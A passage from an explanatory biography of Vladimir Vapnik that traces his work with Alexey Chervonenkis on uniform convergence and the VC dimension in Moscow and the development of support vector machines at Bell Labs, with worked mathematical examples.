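# The career of Vladimir Vapnik, from Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences to Bell Labs and Facebook AI Research

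## Who is Vladimir Vapnik, and how did he come to work on learning machines?

Vladimir Naumovich Vapnik (born 6 December 1936) is a mathematician and computer scientist who, with Alexey Chervonenkis, founded the statistical theory of machine learning, in which computers derive rules from examples. In Moscow in the 1960s, they established the conditions for uniform convergence, under which a machine's performance on past examples reliably indicates its performance on new ones. After moving to the United States, Vapnik helped turn one of their early algorithms into the support vector machine, a widely used classification method. The Franklin Institute awarded him its Benjamin Franklin Medal in 2012, and its profile from that year, *Vladimir Vapnik*, lists credit-card fraud detection, speech and handwriting recognition, medical diagnosis and DNA analysis among the applications of his work.

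To illustrate the basic problem, suppose a post office wants a machine to pick out handwritten 7s on envelopes. Nobody can define exactly what a handwritten 7 looks like, so an engineer collects a thousand images of digits and asks a person to label each one "7" or "not 7". These labelled images are the training set. The machine uses them to choose a decision rule, a function that assigns each image to a class. The post office needs the rule to work on future envelopes, and performing well on such new images is called generalization. A rule can be perfect on the training set and still generalize badly. For example, a machine that stores the thousand images with their labels and answers "not 7" to everything else makes no training errors but misses practically every new 7.

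The idea of learning as choosing one decision rule from a set of candidates may go back to Mikhail Bongard, a Moscow researcher who worked on the biophysics of vision. According to *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015), a volume in Chervonenkis's honour, Vapnik and Chervonenkis took the idea from Bongard.

### From Tashkent to Lerner's laboratory

Vapnik comes from Tashkent, then in Soviet Uzbekistan. He studied mathematics at Uzbek State University in Samarkand, graduated in 1958 and took a job at a research institute in Tashkent. Aleksandr Lerner, a leading Soviet specialist in control theory, came to Tashkent on a business trip and agreed to take the promising young man back to Moscow for postgraduate study. According to Vovk and colleagues, the understanding was that Vapnik would return to strengthen research in Tashkent once he had his candidate's degree,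 roughly a PhD.

It is less clear when Vapnik first encountered the problem of learning. In the BBVA Foundation's *Vladimir Vapnik*, which marks a later award, he recalled that more than fifty years earlier someone had given him the "small, practical problem" of telling oil from water in geological prospecting. He gave no exact date or place. He concluded from such tasks that nobody can give a machine the rule in advance, so it "has to learn the rule" from examples.

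The date of his arrival is also slightly uncertain. Royal Holloway's *Professor Vladimir Vapnik* says he worked at the Moscow institute from 1961, while Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, describe him as a newly admitted doctoral student in 1962. The institute belonged to the Soviet Academy of Sciences and was then called the Institute of Automation and Remote Control. It later became the Institute of Control Sciences.

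He arrived during a boom in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field had been politically suspect in the Soviet Union, partly because its roots lay outside Marxism. The Russian translation of Norbert Wiener's founding book appeared in 1958, and within a few years, under Khrushchev, many people expected cybernetics to solve all kinds of technical, industrial and military problems. Pattern recognition was one of its open questions, and few people were working on it. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik* names only four: Bongard, and three members of the Institute's staff, Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer.

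Vapnik could work on pattern recognition because of how Vadim Trapeznikov, the Institute's director from 1951 to 1987, managed its laboratories. Trapeznikov deliberately encouraged rivalry within and between them. Aizerman's laboratory was the first at the Institute to take up pattern recognition, and Trapeznikov let Lerner's laboratory enter the field as a counterbalance. He also fought antisemitism at the Institute in the 1950s and 1960s, which mattered to Vapnik, who came from a Jewish family, but he abandoned this stance when Lerner later tried to emigrate.

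In 1962 the laboratory put Vapnik to work with Chervonenkis, who was not quite two years younger. Chervonenkis had trained at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, where he heard Aizerman lecture on cybernetics, and his first job had been to build a light organ for a Soviet exhibition in London. Gammerman and Vovk describe him as an engineer hired a few months before Vapnik's admission; Vovk and colleagues say he was also a doctoral student of Lerner's. Either way, the two were junior colleagues under the same head, so the BBVA Foundation is probably mistaken in calling Chervonenkis Vapnik's "pupil". According to institute lore, which Gammerman and Vovk pass on from a colleague's memoir, Vapnik invented new things and Chervonenkis proved them.

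### The generalized portrait

Their first method separates one class of objects from all others by building a vector, the generalized portrait, that summarizes the class. The machine then compares each new object with the portrait. *On a Class of Perceptrons* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1964) describes how to find the portrait.

The machine first turns each object into a vector, a list of numbers. A ten-by-ten grid of light sensors, for example, turns an image of a digit into 100 numbers, or one point in a space of 100 dimensions. In the 1964 design, the sensor readings also passed through a layer of randomly wired "neurons" before they became a vector. Early versions of the method gave every vector a length of one, so each image was a point on the surface of a sphere.

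The scalar product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, is used to compare images. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when two images are identical and falls as they become less similar.

Now let X stand for any 7 in the training set and Y for any other training image. The generalized portrait is the vector φ of length one that satisfies

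(φ, X) ≥ c for every X, and (φ, Y) ≤ c for every Y,

with the threshold c as high as possible. All the points whose scalar product with φ is exactly c form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line on a sheet of paper. The 7s lie on one side of it, or on it, and the other digits on the far side. Pushing c up means moving φ as close as possible to the least typical 7, the one that resembles the portrait least.

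In a two-dimensional example, three 7s lie on a circle at angles of 10, 30 and 50 degrees, and a different digit lies at 100 degrees. The best portrait points to 30 degrees, halfway between the outermost 7s, and the threshold is the cosine of 20 degrees, about 0.94. The other digit scores only 0.34, well below the threshold. The two outer 7s are exactly on the threshold, and the portrait is a weighted sum of them alone, with a weight of about 0.53 each. Deleting the middle 7, or moving it anywhere between the other two, would not change the portrait.

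Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in general that whenever a hyperplane can separate the classes in this way, there is exactly one best portrait, and it is a weighted sum of the training vectors that lie exactly on the threshold. The 1964 English translation calls these "extreme vectors", but they are usually called marginal vectors, and they are the forerunners of the support vectors for which the support vector machine is named. Members of the class have positive weights in the sum, and outsiders have negative ones. The argument is geometric. If φ pointed even slightly out of the space that the marginal vectors span, a small rotation back towards that space would raise the threshold without breaking any of the conditions, so φ could not have been the best choice. If a marginal vector had a weight of the wrong sign, a rotation could likewise improve φ.

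Because of this result, the machine they designed needed to keep only the marginal vectors in memory after each round of training. If it misclassified an image, the operator signalled an error, and the machine added that image's vector to its memory, recalculated the portrait and discarded any vectors no longer in the sum.

The Institute's equipment also shaped the method. In 1962 and 1963 the Institute had only analogue computers, which solve equations by letting electrical quantities in a circuit settle into balance. Entering data was laborious because someone had to set a resistor for each number. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore rewrote the problem so that they didn't have to enter the vectors themselves. Since the portrait is a weighted sum of training vectors, its scalar product with any image is the same weighted sum of the training vectors' scalar products with that image. The weights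 are the only unknowns, and finding them requires only the scalar products of the training vectors with one another.

They then wrote a system of differential equations with one weight for each training vector. The weight of a 7 rises while that 7 is below the threshold, and a weak decay term brings it back to zero once the 7 is safely above. For the other digits, the signs are reversed. When the circuit settles, its weights approximate those of the portrait, and weaker decay makes the approximation more accurate.

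Using scalar products greatly reduced the amount of input. Twenty images of 100 numbers each contain 2,000 numbers, but there are only 190 scalar products between different images, however fine the grid of sensors. Vovk and colleagues recount that the two researchers worked out these products by hand or on calculators, then adjusted the resistors to match. This form of the method lost much of its appeal when the first digital computers reached the Institute in 1964, and Vapnik did not return to it for decades.

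The 1964 portrait had a weakness in generalizing to new examples. Its boundary runs through the marginal vectors, so in the example above the machine would reject a new 7 at 9 degrees for falling just outside. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already considered a remedy in 1962, which they published in 1968. It requires the other digits to score no more than kc, where k is a fixed number below 1. This forces a gap between the classes, and the machine can place its cut-off inside that gap.

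### Rivals, two papers and a thesis

In an *Acceptance speech* of 2021, Vapnik sharply distinguished his own tradition, which started from a mathematical analysis of generalization, from that of the perceptron. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had modelled the perceptron, a learning machine and an ancestor of today's neural networks, on the brain. The two traditions were closer in the 1960s. The 1964 paper has "perceptrons" in its title, and its design keeps Rosenblatt's field of receptors and his randomly connected neurons, but its learning unit is new. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote that earlier training methods could not guarantee that a perceptron would find weights that recognize the patterns, even where such weights exist, and that their own method could.

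That advantage looked smaller by the autumn of 1963. Chervonenkis (2015) recalled a talk in which Aizerman presented Novikoff's theorem that a simple perceptron cycling through its training examples makes at most D²/ρ² errors in total, where D is the diameter of the whole set of points and ρ is the distance between the two classes. So if there is a gap between the classes, the perceptron also finds a rule that separates them. The generalized portrait still differed in picking out one well-defined best vector, while a perceptron stops at the first error-free one it reaches.

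Meanwhile, Aizerman's group, which Chervonenkis jokingly called "the Aizermans", was developing its own approach. Both laboratories published papers in the journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* in June 1964. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that their algorithm converges in a finite number of steps. *A class of algorithms for pattern recognition learning*, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1964), immediately follows it, starting on page 937.

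The first two publications on the generalized portrait address different problems, though accounts often treat them as one. Vapnik wrote the first with Lerner; they submitted it on 26 December 1962, and it appeared in 1963. It concerns what is now called unsupervised learning, in which the examples are unlabelled and the machine has to find the groups itself. In this paper, a collection of patterns falls into groups if each group has a vector, its portrait, whose scalar product with every member of the group is higher than with any pattern outside it. As Gammerman and Vovk point out, Vapnik and Lerner did not settle on one precise problem that the portraits must solve. They suggested making the threshold for a given group as high as possible. They also suggested making the portraits of different groups as different as possible, but this constrains the portraits very little, since with two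 groups it requires only that they point in opposite directions.

The paper with Chervonenkis went to the journal on 21 February 1963, eight weeks after the first, and came out in January 1964. In this paper, a teacher supplies the labels. It introduced the exact optimization problem, the proof that it has one solution, the marginal vectors and the reduction to scalar products. In *Early History of Support Vector Machines*, Chervonenkis (2013) wrote that the ideas behind the later method first appeared in print in 1964, which is correct for these elements. The bylines don't reliably show who thought of what, because all three men had been discussing the method since 1962.

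Vapnik defended his candidate thesis, on the generalized portrait, at the Institute in 1964. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vladimir Vapnik* lists Lerner as his adviser. The Franklin Institute calls the degree a doctorate in statistics, which is an odd label because the generalized portrait is a geometric method. But he and Chervonenkis had begun to bring probability into their research in March 1963. They needed it because geometry alone could not explain why a portrait that makes no errors on the training set should make few on new images. Under his agreement with Lerner, Vapnik was now due back in Tashkent, but he stayed at the Institute in Moscow until 1990.

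## What did he and Alexey Chervonenkis prove in Moscow, and how was it received?

A rule can make no errors on the training set and still fail on new objects, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted to know what else makes a rule trustworthy.

Their first attempt, in the autumn of 1962, did not involve probability. A teacher labels objects using one of N known rules, and the learner eliminates every rule that disagrees with a label. They hoped that about log N well-chosen examples would leave only the teacher's rule, much as about log N weighings can find one counterfeit coin among N. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015), which he wrote for colleagues in 2004, gives the counterexample that ended this hope. It has N − 1 objects and N rules. Each of the first N − 1 rules puts just one object in class I, a different one for each rule, and the last rule puts none there. If the teacher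 uses the last rule, each example eliminates at most one other rule, so the learner has to see all N − 1 objects.

In March 1963 Vapnik and Chervonenkis changed the problem. They now assumed that the examples and the future cases came at random from the same fixed but unknown source. The learner no longer had to identify the teacher's rule, only to find one that rarely disagreed with it.

### A bound for N rules

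The new problem has two settings. The tolerated error rate, κ, is the largest share of new objects that the chosen rule may get wrong. The allowed chance of failure, η, is the probability that the machine chooses a rule with an error rate above κ.

Call a rule bad if its error rate exceeds κ. A particular bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − κ, so it labels all l training examples correctly with probability below (1 − κ)^l. There are at most N bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them survives the whole training set is at most

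N(1 − κ)^l.

If this number is no greater than η, then with probability at least 1 − η every surviving rule is good, and the machine may choose any of them. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − κ) is at least κ, gives a sufficient number of examples:

l ≥ (ln N − ln η)/κ.

With η = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, a machine choosing among 1,000 rules needs 100 examples. With a million rules it needs 169, so multiplying the number of rules by a thousand adds only 69 examples.

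The bound covers every algorithm that makes no errors on the training set. Lyudmila Dronfort, who worked on the result with Vapnik and Chervonenkis, named these "algorithms with full memory". The three prepared a paper for a conference of young specialists that spring. According to Vovk and colleagues, the proof contains the idea of "probably approximately correct" learning, which other researchers reinvented much later.

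Vapnik and Chervonenkis could also apply the bound to hyperplanes if each of the n sensors reports only 0 or 1. There are then 2^n possible images, and hyperplanes can divide them in at most about 2^(n²) ways. With the same κ and η, a grid of 100 sensors requires some 69,000 examples. This is a lot, but Chervonenkis recalled that they were very glad to have any theoretical justification for such a method. The more serious limitation was that N had to be finite. If the sensors give continuous readings, there are infinitely many hyperplanes and the formula is useless.

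### The argument with Khurgin

Many of their colleagues did not see why N should appear in the bound. Yakov Tsypkin, another pioneer of learning systems at the Institute, held that stochastic approximation had already solved the problem for a continuum of rules, and he did not want to hear about finite sets. The proofs for that method showed that learning eventually converges, but not how fast.

Yakov Khurgin, a mathematics professor at Moscow's oil and gas university and a friend of Lerner's, went further. He and his student Loginov calculated that about 300 observations are enough to come within 10% of the best achievable error rate, and about 10,000 to come within 1%, with no restriction on the rules. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had to review the paper, and in the summer of 1965 the two sides argued heatedly.

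Bernoulli's theorem says that the observed error rate of any fixed rule approaches its true error rate as examples accumulate. Khurgin argued that since this holds for any rule, it holds for the one the machine chooses. Chervonenkis replied that looking for the best rule is like going to a venereal clinic. The chance of randomly meeting a syphilitic in Moscow might be one in 100,000, he said, but it is much higher in the clinic, even though the clinic is also in Moscow.

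Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 1,000 rules all label objects by coin toss and the training set has ten examples. Any particular rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten correctly, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%. A machine that searches for an error-free rule will then choose it, although it will be wrong on half of all new objects.

Khurgin complained that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were "demanding uniform convergence", and Chervonenkis agreed that they were. According to Gammerman and Vovk, this was the first time anyone had used the term in this context. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between observed and true error rates, across all the rules, becomes small, so the guarantee also covers a rule chosen after seeing the data.

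But Vapnik and Chervonenkis could not yet prove such a guarantee for the rules that mattered most. When Loginov asked whether they doubted that minimizing training errors works for linear rules, they said they believed it did but could not prove it without assuming discrete inputs. That September, at a national conference on automatic control aboard a ship on the Black Sea, Aizerman's group, Tsypkin, Khurgin and others gave talk after talk on algorithms that always converge. Kovalevskii, a professor from Kiev who was building a reading machine, asked Vapnik and Chervonenkis why they didn't stop the speakers, but the two had no alternative to offer.

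### The summer of 1966

The way out began with a simple observation about the generalized portrait, which Chervonenkis made in June 1966. Build the portrait from l + 1 random examples and then remove the last one. The portrait changes only if that example was a marginal vector. If it was not, the portrait built from the other l examples would have classified it correctly. Any of the l + 1 examples is equally likely to come last, and in n dimensions the number of marginal vectors is in general at most n. So the average chance of an error on a new object is at most

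n/(l + 1).

With 100 sensors, 999 examples bring this down to 10%. The guarantee holds only on average over training sets, so it is a weaker kind of guarantee than the 1963 bound, but it no longer requires the sensors to be discrete. Vapnik thought the result too simple to publish and was embarrassed that they had overlooked it, and it did not appear until 1974.

They then replaced the single test example with a second sample. Training on l examples and testing on l fresh ones is equivalent to drawing 2l examples at once and splitting them at random. Two rules that label all 2l examples alike can be treated as one. Even an infinite class of rules therefore produces only a finite number of labellings of those examples, and this number can replace N in the old argument. Chervonenkis wrote that they came up with the growth function the same day.

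The growth function m(l) of a class of rules is the largest number of different ways its rules can label l points, wherever the points lie. With two labels, it cannot exceed 2^l. Straight lines in the plane can produce all 8 labellings of three points that do not lie in a row, so m(3) = 8. Four points have 16 labellings, but if they are the corners of a square, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other, which rules out two. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, which also rules out two. No arrangement allows more than 14, so m(4) = 14. For ten points, lines produce at most 92 of the 1,024 labellings, and for a hundred points, fewer than 10,000 of about 10^30. Thomas Cover had published the formula for these figures in 1965, using a method the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli devised in the 1850s.

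The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for lines in the plane and n + 1 for hyperplanes in n dimensions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found that only two kinds of growth are possible for m(l), the largest number of different labelings a class can produce on l points. It equals 2^l for every l if the VC dimension is infinite, and otherwise grows no faster than a polynomial in l. No class has an intermediate growth rate such as 2^√l.

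This split matters because the chance that a particular bad rule fits the training set falls exponentially with l. If the number of labellings grows only polynomially, the total probability of failure therefore goes to zero. A machine that memorizes its training images belongs to the exponential case, because it can reproduce any labelling of any number of images.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the same reasoning to rules that make some training errors, which gave them a sufficient condition for uniform convergence. But they had what Chervonenkis called an "inferiority complex" and worried that someone would say uniform convergence might hold far more widely, so they looked for a condition that was also necessary. The growth function counts labellings for the worst possible placement of the points. For a particular source of examples, they instead used the average logarithm of the number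 of labellings, which they called the entropy. They showed that uniform convergence holds exactly when the entropy per example tends to zero. A finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds uniformly over all sources.

In July 1966 the split into two kinds of growth was still only a suspicion. Vapnik said that even if it were true, it would be very difficult to prove. Chervonenkis produced a proof two months later. Gammerman and Vovk take this story from a colleague's reminiscences, and it agrees with the institute lore that one man was the inventor and the other the prover. It is hard to assign credit much more precisely, because the fullest account of that summer is Chervonenkis's own and the two men signed their papers in Russian alphabetical order, which always puts Vapnik first. Vapnik did have a strong say in how they presented their work. He held back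 the simple bound, and he proposed keeping the name "generalized portrait" for every new version of the method, which Chervonenkis accepted.

### "Not statistics"

In 1966 they wrote a full paper with proofs and a short announcement of the results for *Doklady*, the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *Doklady* accepted a note only if a member of the Academy presented it, and they hoped Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory, would present theirs. The journal forwarded the note to Kolmogorov, who passed it to another leading probabilist, Boris Gnedenko.

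After a long silence, Vapnik and Chervonenkis traced the note to Gnedenko. He told them that their work was not statistics, which was what he, Kolmogorov and their students did, and that there was no chance he or his students would work in the new area. Trapeznikov, the Institute's director, eventually presented the note. His name replaced Kolmogorov's, and the subject heading changed from "Probability theory" to "Cybernetics". The journal's online record for *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968) gives 6 October 1967 as the date of receipt. Gammerman and Vovk's bibliography gives the same day in 1966, probably by mistake, since their own account of the episode also has 1967.

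The published note is three pages long. Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher, calls it the true beginning of statistical learning theory in *In hindsight*. He points out that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were already presenting uniform convergence as necessary for constructing learning algorithms. They stated the theorem about the two kinds of growth without proof, probably for lack of space, and did not yet spell out the VC dimension as a separate concept.

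The note quickly won recognition in the United States, where the American Mathematical Society published a translation and Richard Dudley of MIT wrote in *Mathematical Reviews* in 1969 that it announced "very interesting results". Vapnik later told Bottou that this review was instrumental in getting permission to publish the full paper, which they submitted to a journal of probability theory in May 1969. In that paper, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), Vapnik and Chervonenkis start from Bernoulli's theorem for a single event and ask when the same sample will serve for a whole class of events. Dudley reviewed this paper enthusiastically too, though he later showed that one of its technical assumptions, about which quantities have well-defined probabilities, is too weak for the proof.

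### Sauer and Shelah

The theorem about the two kinds of growth is now usually called Sauer's lemma. Norbert Sauer, a mathematician in Calgary, published a proof in 1972 without learning machines in mind. He told Bottou that Paul Erdős had mentioned the question on a visit and that he found a proof within a few weeks. Saharon Shelah came to the result from mathematical logic. Sauer had heard that Shelah asked a colleague, Perles, to prove such a lemma, that both men forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked Perles again. Bottou could not find the lemma in Shelah's 1972 papers, but he reports in *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* that Dudley located it in one of the definitions.

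Sauer's version is sharper. Lines can split ten points in the plane in at most 92 ways. Sauer's bound is 176, while the 1971 argument shows only that the number is below 386. Both bounds are polynomial, so the difference hardly affects learning theory. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the sharp form by 1974. *About the origins of the VC lemma* (Bottou, 2011) includes a comment by Dudley that they could well have found it independently, since the only non-Russian works they cited in 1974 dated from 1967 or earlier.

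Vapnik and Chervonenkis were therefore the first to state the theorem, in 1968, and the first to publish a proof, in 1971. Sauer proved it independently, but the question may have come from their work. Bottou suspects that the theorem, stated without proof in 1968, or Dudley's review of it, caught Erdős's attention. Gammerman and Vovk also think it likely that the reviews spread the conjecture, but there is no direct evidence.

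### The book of 1974 and its uses

Vapnik and Chervonenkis collected their results in *Theory of Pattern Recognition*, published in Moscow in 1974, where they called the VC dimension the "capacity" of a class. Dudley later coined the abbreviation "VC", and Gammerman and Vovk trace the name "VC dimension" to a 1986 conference paper.

The book also presents structural risk minimization, a way of deciding how complex a rule the data can support. Uniform convergence limits a rule's true error rate to its training error rate plus an allowance that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A class with more capacity fits the training set better but has a larger allowance. The method arranges classes in order of increasing capacity, each containing the one before, finds the best rule in each, and chooses the rule with the lowest sum of training error and allowance. If a low-capacity class leaves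 8% training errors with an allowance of 5%, and a high-capacity class leaves 1% with an allowance of 20%, the limits are 13% and 21%, so the method selects the low-capacity class. In practice the original allowances are far too pessimistic to use, and Bottou notes that useful bounds have to take account of the particular data and algorithm.

Another part of the book covers the generalized portrait and the optimal separating hyperplane, which the two had introduced with a co-author in 1973. The optimal hyperplane separates two classes while staying as far as possible from both. Vapnik and Chervonenkis advised constructing it in a richer feature space where necessary, though they did not yet use kernels to do so. Dudley's review appeared in 1979, five years after the book and in the same year as its German translation.

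By then Vapnik and Chervonenkis had left Lerner's laboratory for Petrovskii's, where they worked from 1971. The Institute of Control Sciences counts medical diagnosis and the selection of risk groups, a joint project with the national cancer centre, among the most significant applications of their methods. The bibliography of *On the Work of the Institute of Control Sciences*, a history of the Institute's research on pattern recognition, lists a 1971 paper on using X-rays to tell cancer of the oesophagus from other lesions. Its lead author, T. G. Glazkova, worked with Vapnik on the portrait programs. Vapnik also co-wrote a 1974 paper on forecasting dangerous weather and a 1980 paper on ranking drugs for clinical tests.

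Chervonenkis developed the best-known geological application. In 1968 he began working with a Moscow geological institute on Murun-Tau, a giant gold deposit in the Uzbek desert. Engineers there drilled a grid of boreholes ten metres deep and judged the block of rock around each hole by the sample from that hole alone. The measurements were inaccurate, and a narrow hole may be much richer or poorer than the rock around it. Chervonenkis estimated how gold concentrations at different points are correlated in three dimensions, so that samples from neighbouring holes could improve the estimate for each block. His system for marking out the ore went into operation in 1986, and the Institute of Control Sciences' *Alexey Ya. Chervonenkis* records that he received the USSR State Prize for it in 1987.

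### Lerner's refusal and the second degree

From 1971 Lerner was a refusenik, a Soviet Jew whom the authorities would not allow to emigrate. A 1977 letter in the newspaper *Izvestiya* called him the leader of "an espionage nest", and he did not reach Israel until 1988. The Institute's Jewish scientists also seem to have lost the protection of Trapeznikov, the sponsor of the 1968 note, because of Lerner's decision to leave. Vapnik and Chervonenkis moved to Petrovskii's laboratory the year Lerner became a refusenik. The two events may be connected, but the Institute gives no reason for the move.

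Chervonenkis received his candidate's degree in 1971 for a thesis on uniform convergence and never submitted one for the higher degree of doctor of sciences. Vapnik earned that degree in 1984, on his second attempt. Vovk and colleagues attribute his difficulty in getting it mainly to antisemitism at the Institute. A lack of scientific standing can hardly have been the reason, since by then Springer in New York had published *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data* (1982), the English edition of a book he had written alone.

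## What did the move to Bell Labs change?

Vapnik left Moscow for the United States around the end of 1990. The Franklin Institute records an extended visit in 1989 and permanent emigration in 1991, while Columbia University's *Vladimir Vapnik awarded the IEEE John von Neumann Medal* (2016) dates the move to 1990, and other biographies specify the end of that year. The dates may refer to different events, such as his departure and the start of his job at AT&T Bell Labs. He was certainly at Bell Labs in 1991, when *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, his paper for a neural-network conference, listed his address as the laboratory in Holmdel, New Jersey, and reported tests of his ideas on zip-code recognition.

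Vapnik's research was known in the West before he arrived, so the Engineering and Technology History Wiki overstates the change when it calls his work unknown there. Dudley had been reviewing it since 1969, Springer had published the 1982 book in New York, and the name "VC dimension" was already in use. However, Western readers knew him for his theorems rather than for a learning machine. In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) himself described the theory as purely theoretical until the 1990s, when the support vector machine made it a tool for creating practical algorithms.

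### A corridor in Holmdel

Vapnik joined Larry Jackel's Adaptive Systems Research Department. Most of its members worked on neural networks, which pass an image through layers of simple units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Yann LeCun, who designed such networks to read digits, worked on the same corridor and later headed the group. LeCun said his job as Vapnik's boss was to make sure that people like Vapnik could do their research "with minimal friction and distraction", according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*.

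At Bell Labs, Vapnik shared an office with Isabelle Guyon. In Paris in 1989, she had compared neural networks with several older methods, including the potential functions of Aizerman's group. The same year, two physicists working nearby, Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth, published minover, an algorithm for finding the hyperplane with the widest margin between two classes. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that she was trying to improve on minover while Vapnik was advocating his own margin algorithm from the 1960s, and that they had heated discussions about it.

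Her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building dedicated hardware for neural networks in the same department. In 1991 the couple had three months left before moving to Berkeley, and Boser decided to spend them programming Vapnik's algorithm.

### The widest margin

The algorithm Boser programmed looks for the hyperplane that separates two classes with the most room on either side. Give each training example x a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The hyperplane consists of the points where w·x + b = 0. Here w is a vector, b is a number and the dot stands for the scalar product. Every training example has to satisfy

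y(w·x + b) ≥ 1.

The gap between the classes is then 2/|w| wide, where |w| is the length of w, so the gap is widest when w is shortest. Finding the shortest w is a quadratic programming problem, for which standard software existed. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, stress that the problem has no local minima, so the result does not depend on where the search starts, which was not guaranteed with neural networks.

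As with the generalized portrait, the solution is a weighted sum of the marginal vectors, now called support vectors. The machine classifies a new object x by the sign of

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b,

where αᵢ is the weight of the support vector xᵢ.

Boser and colleagues explicitly based their algorithm on the generalized portrait. They considered fixing b in advance, as the portrait method does, but chose to adjust it along with w because this gives the widest possible margin. They warned, however, that the classifier with the widest margin need not generalize best.

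### The kernel

The linear version had some early success, but a hyperplane is a very simple boundary. Vapnik suggested adding products of the original features, such as the brightness of one pixel multiplied by that of another. A hyperplane in this larger space corresponds to a curved boundary in the original one. But with 200 inputs, there are so many products that a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 may require a space of a billion dimensions.

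Guyon proposed a way around this that she knew from the potential functions. The formula for f(x) uses the training examples only in scalar products. A kernel is a function K(u, v) that directly gives the scalar product of u and v in the richer space, so the machine can use K in place of each scalar product and never has to construct that space.

A small example shows how this works. Put two points of class A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two points of class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). They are the corners of a square with each class on a diagonal, so no straight line separates them. Now replace each point (x₁, x₂) with the three numbers

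(x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²).

Both A points become (1, √2, 1) and both B points become (1, −√2, 1). A plane halfway between them separates the classes. The scalar product of two such triples is

u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂² = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)² = (u·v)².

So the machine can take the ordinary scalar product in two dimensions and square it. With a weight of 1/8 for each of the four points and b = 0, the decision function satisfies all the conditions and has the widest margin. To classify the new point (2, 1), the machine computes its scalar products with the two A points, 3 and −3, and with the two B points, 1 and −1. Squaring them gives 9, 9, 1 and 1, so

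f = (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/8 = 2,

which is positive, and the point belongs to class A. Multiplying out the formula for any point gives f = x₁x₂. The curved boundary is therefore the pair of coordinate axes.

In this case the kernel saves almost no work, but for an image of 256 pixels and a polynomial of degree 7, the richer space has about 10¹⁶ dimensions, and the kernel still needs only one scalar product of two 256-number vectors, raised to a power. A function of two vectors can serve as a kernel only if it equals a scalar product in some space. Mercer's theorem identifies the functions that do. They include functions that fall off with the distance between u and v, like the potential functions of 1964.

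Vapnik at first resisted Guyon's proposal because, by her account, a competing team at his old institute had invented potential functions. The rivalry that Trapeznikov had encouraged between Lerner's and Aizerman's laboratories was by then almost thirty years old. Boser tried the kernel anyway, and it worked.

In *Support Vector Machine Software*, Bottou recalls that everyone in the group was very excited. Boser's program followed a suggestion in Vapnik's 1982 book and considered every pair of examples from different classes. Bottou then wrote a second program that handled the examples individually and named it GP2, for "Generalized Portrait version 2". Both the 1992 method and its successor processed large training sets in portions, keeping the support vectors of each portion and adding only new examples that violated the conditions. The 1964 perceptron design had saved memory in much the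 same way.

### The soft margin

The 1992 algorithm tried to separate the training examples without error, so one mislabelled or illegible digit near the boundary could shift the whole hyperplane. Boser and colleagues saw some advantage in this, because such images received the largest weights and were easy to find and delete. But deleting them was a separate step, and some data cannot be separated without error.

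Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, built tolerance for errors into the method. Corinna Cortes, who had joined the department, started from Bottou's program. Each training example now has a slack ξ, a number that is zero or positive, and the condition becomes

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ.

An example with a slack of 0.3 lies inside the gap but on the correct side of the hyperplane, while one with a slack of 1.5 is on the wrong side. Ideally the machine would minimize the number of errors, but that problem is NP-complete in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case. Cortes and Vapnik therefore penalized the total slack instead. The machine minimizes

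½ w·w + C·F(Σξ),

where F is a convex function that grows with the total slack and C is a constant that the user chooses. A large C makes training errors expensive and narrows the margin, and a small C accepts more errors for a wider one. For their experiments they squared the total slack. An appendix covers the simpler version without the square, which later became standard.

This trade-off is a form of structural risk minimization. Hyperplanes with a limit on |w| can have a lower VC dimension than the full set of hyperplanes, so a wider margin can mean less capacity. The user sets the balance between capacity and training errors with C. Bottou dates this last step to 1994, but the journal *Machine Learning* had received the manuscript in May 1993.

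### Reading digits

Cortes and Vapnik tested the method on two collections of handwritten digits. The smaller, which the US Postal Service had recorded from actual mail, contained 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images of 16 by 16 pixels. They centred, straightened and smoothed the images, then trained ten classifiers, one for each digit. They labelled each image with the digit whose classifier gave the highest output. They tried polynomial kernels of seven different degrees.

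| Degree of polynomial | Test error | Support vectors per classifier | Dimensions of the richer space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | about 10⁶ |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | about 10⁹ |
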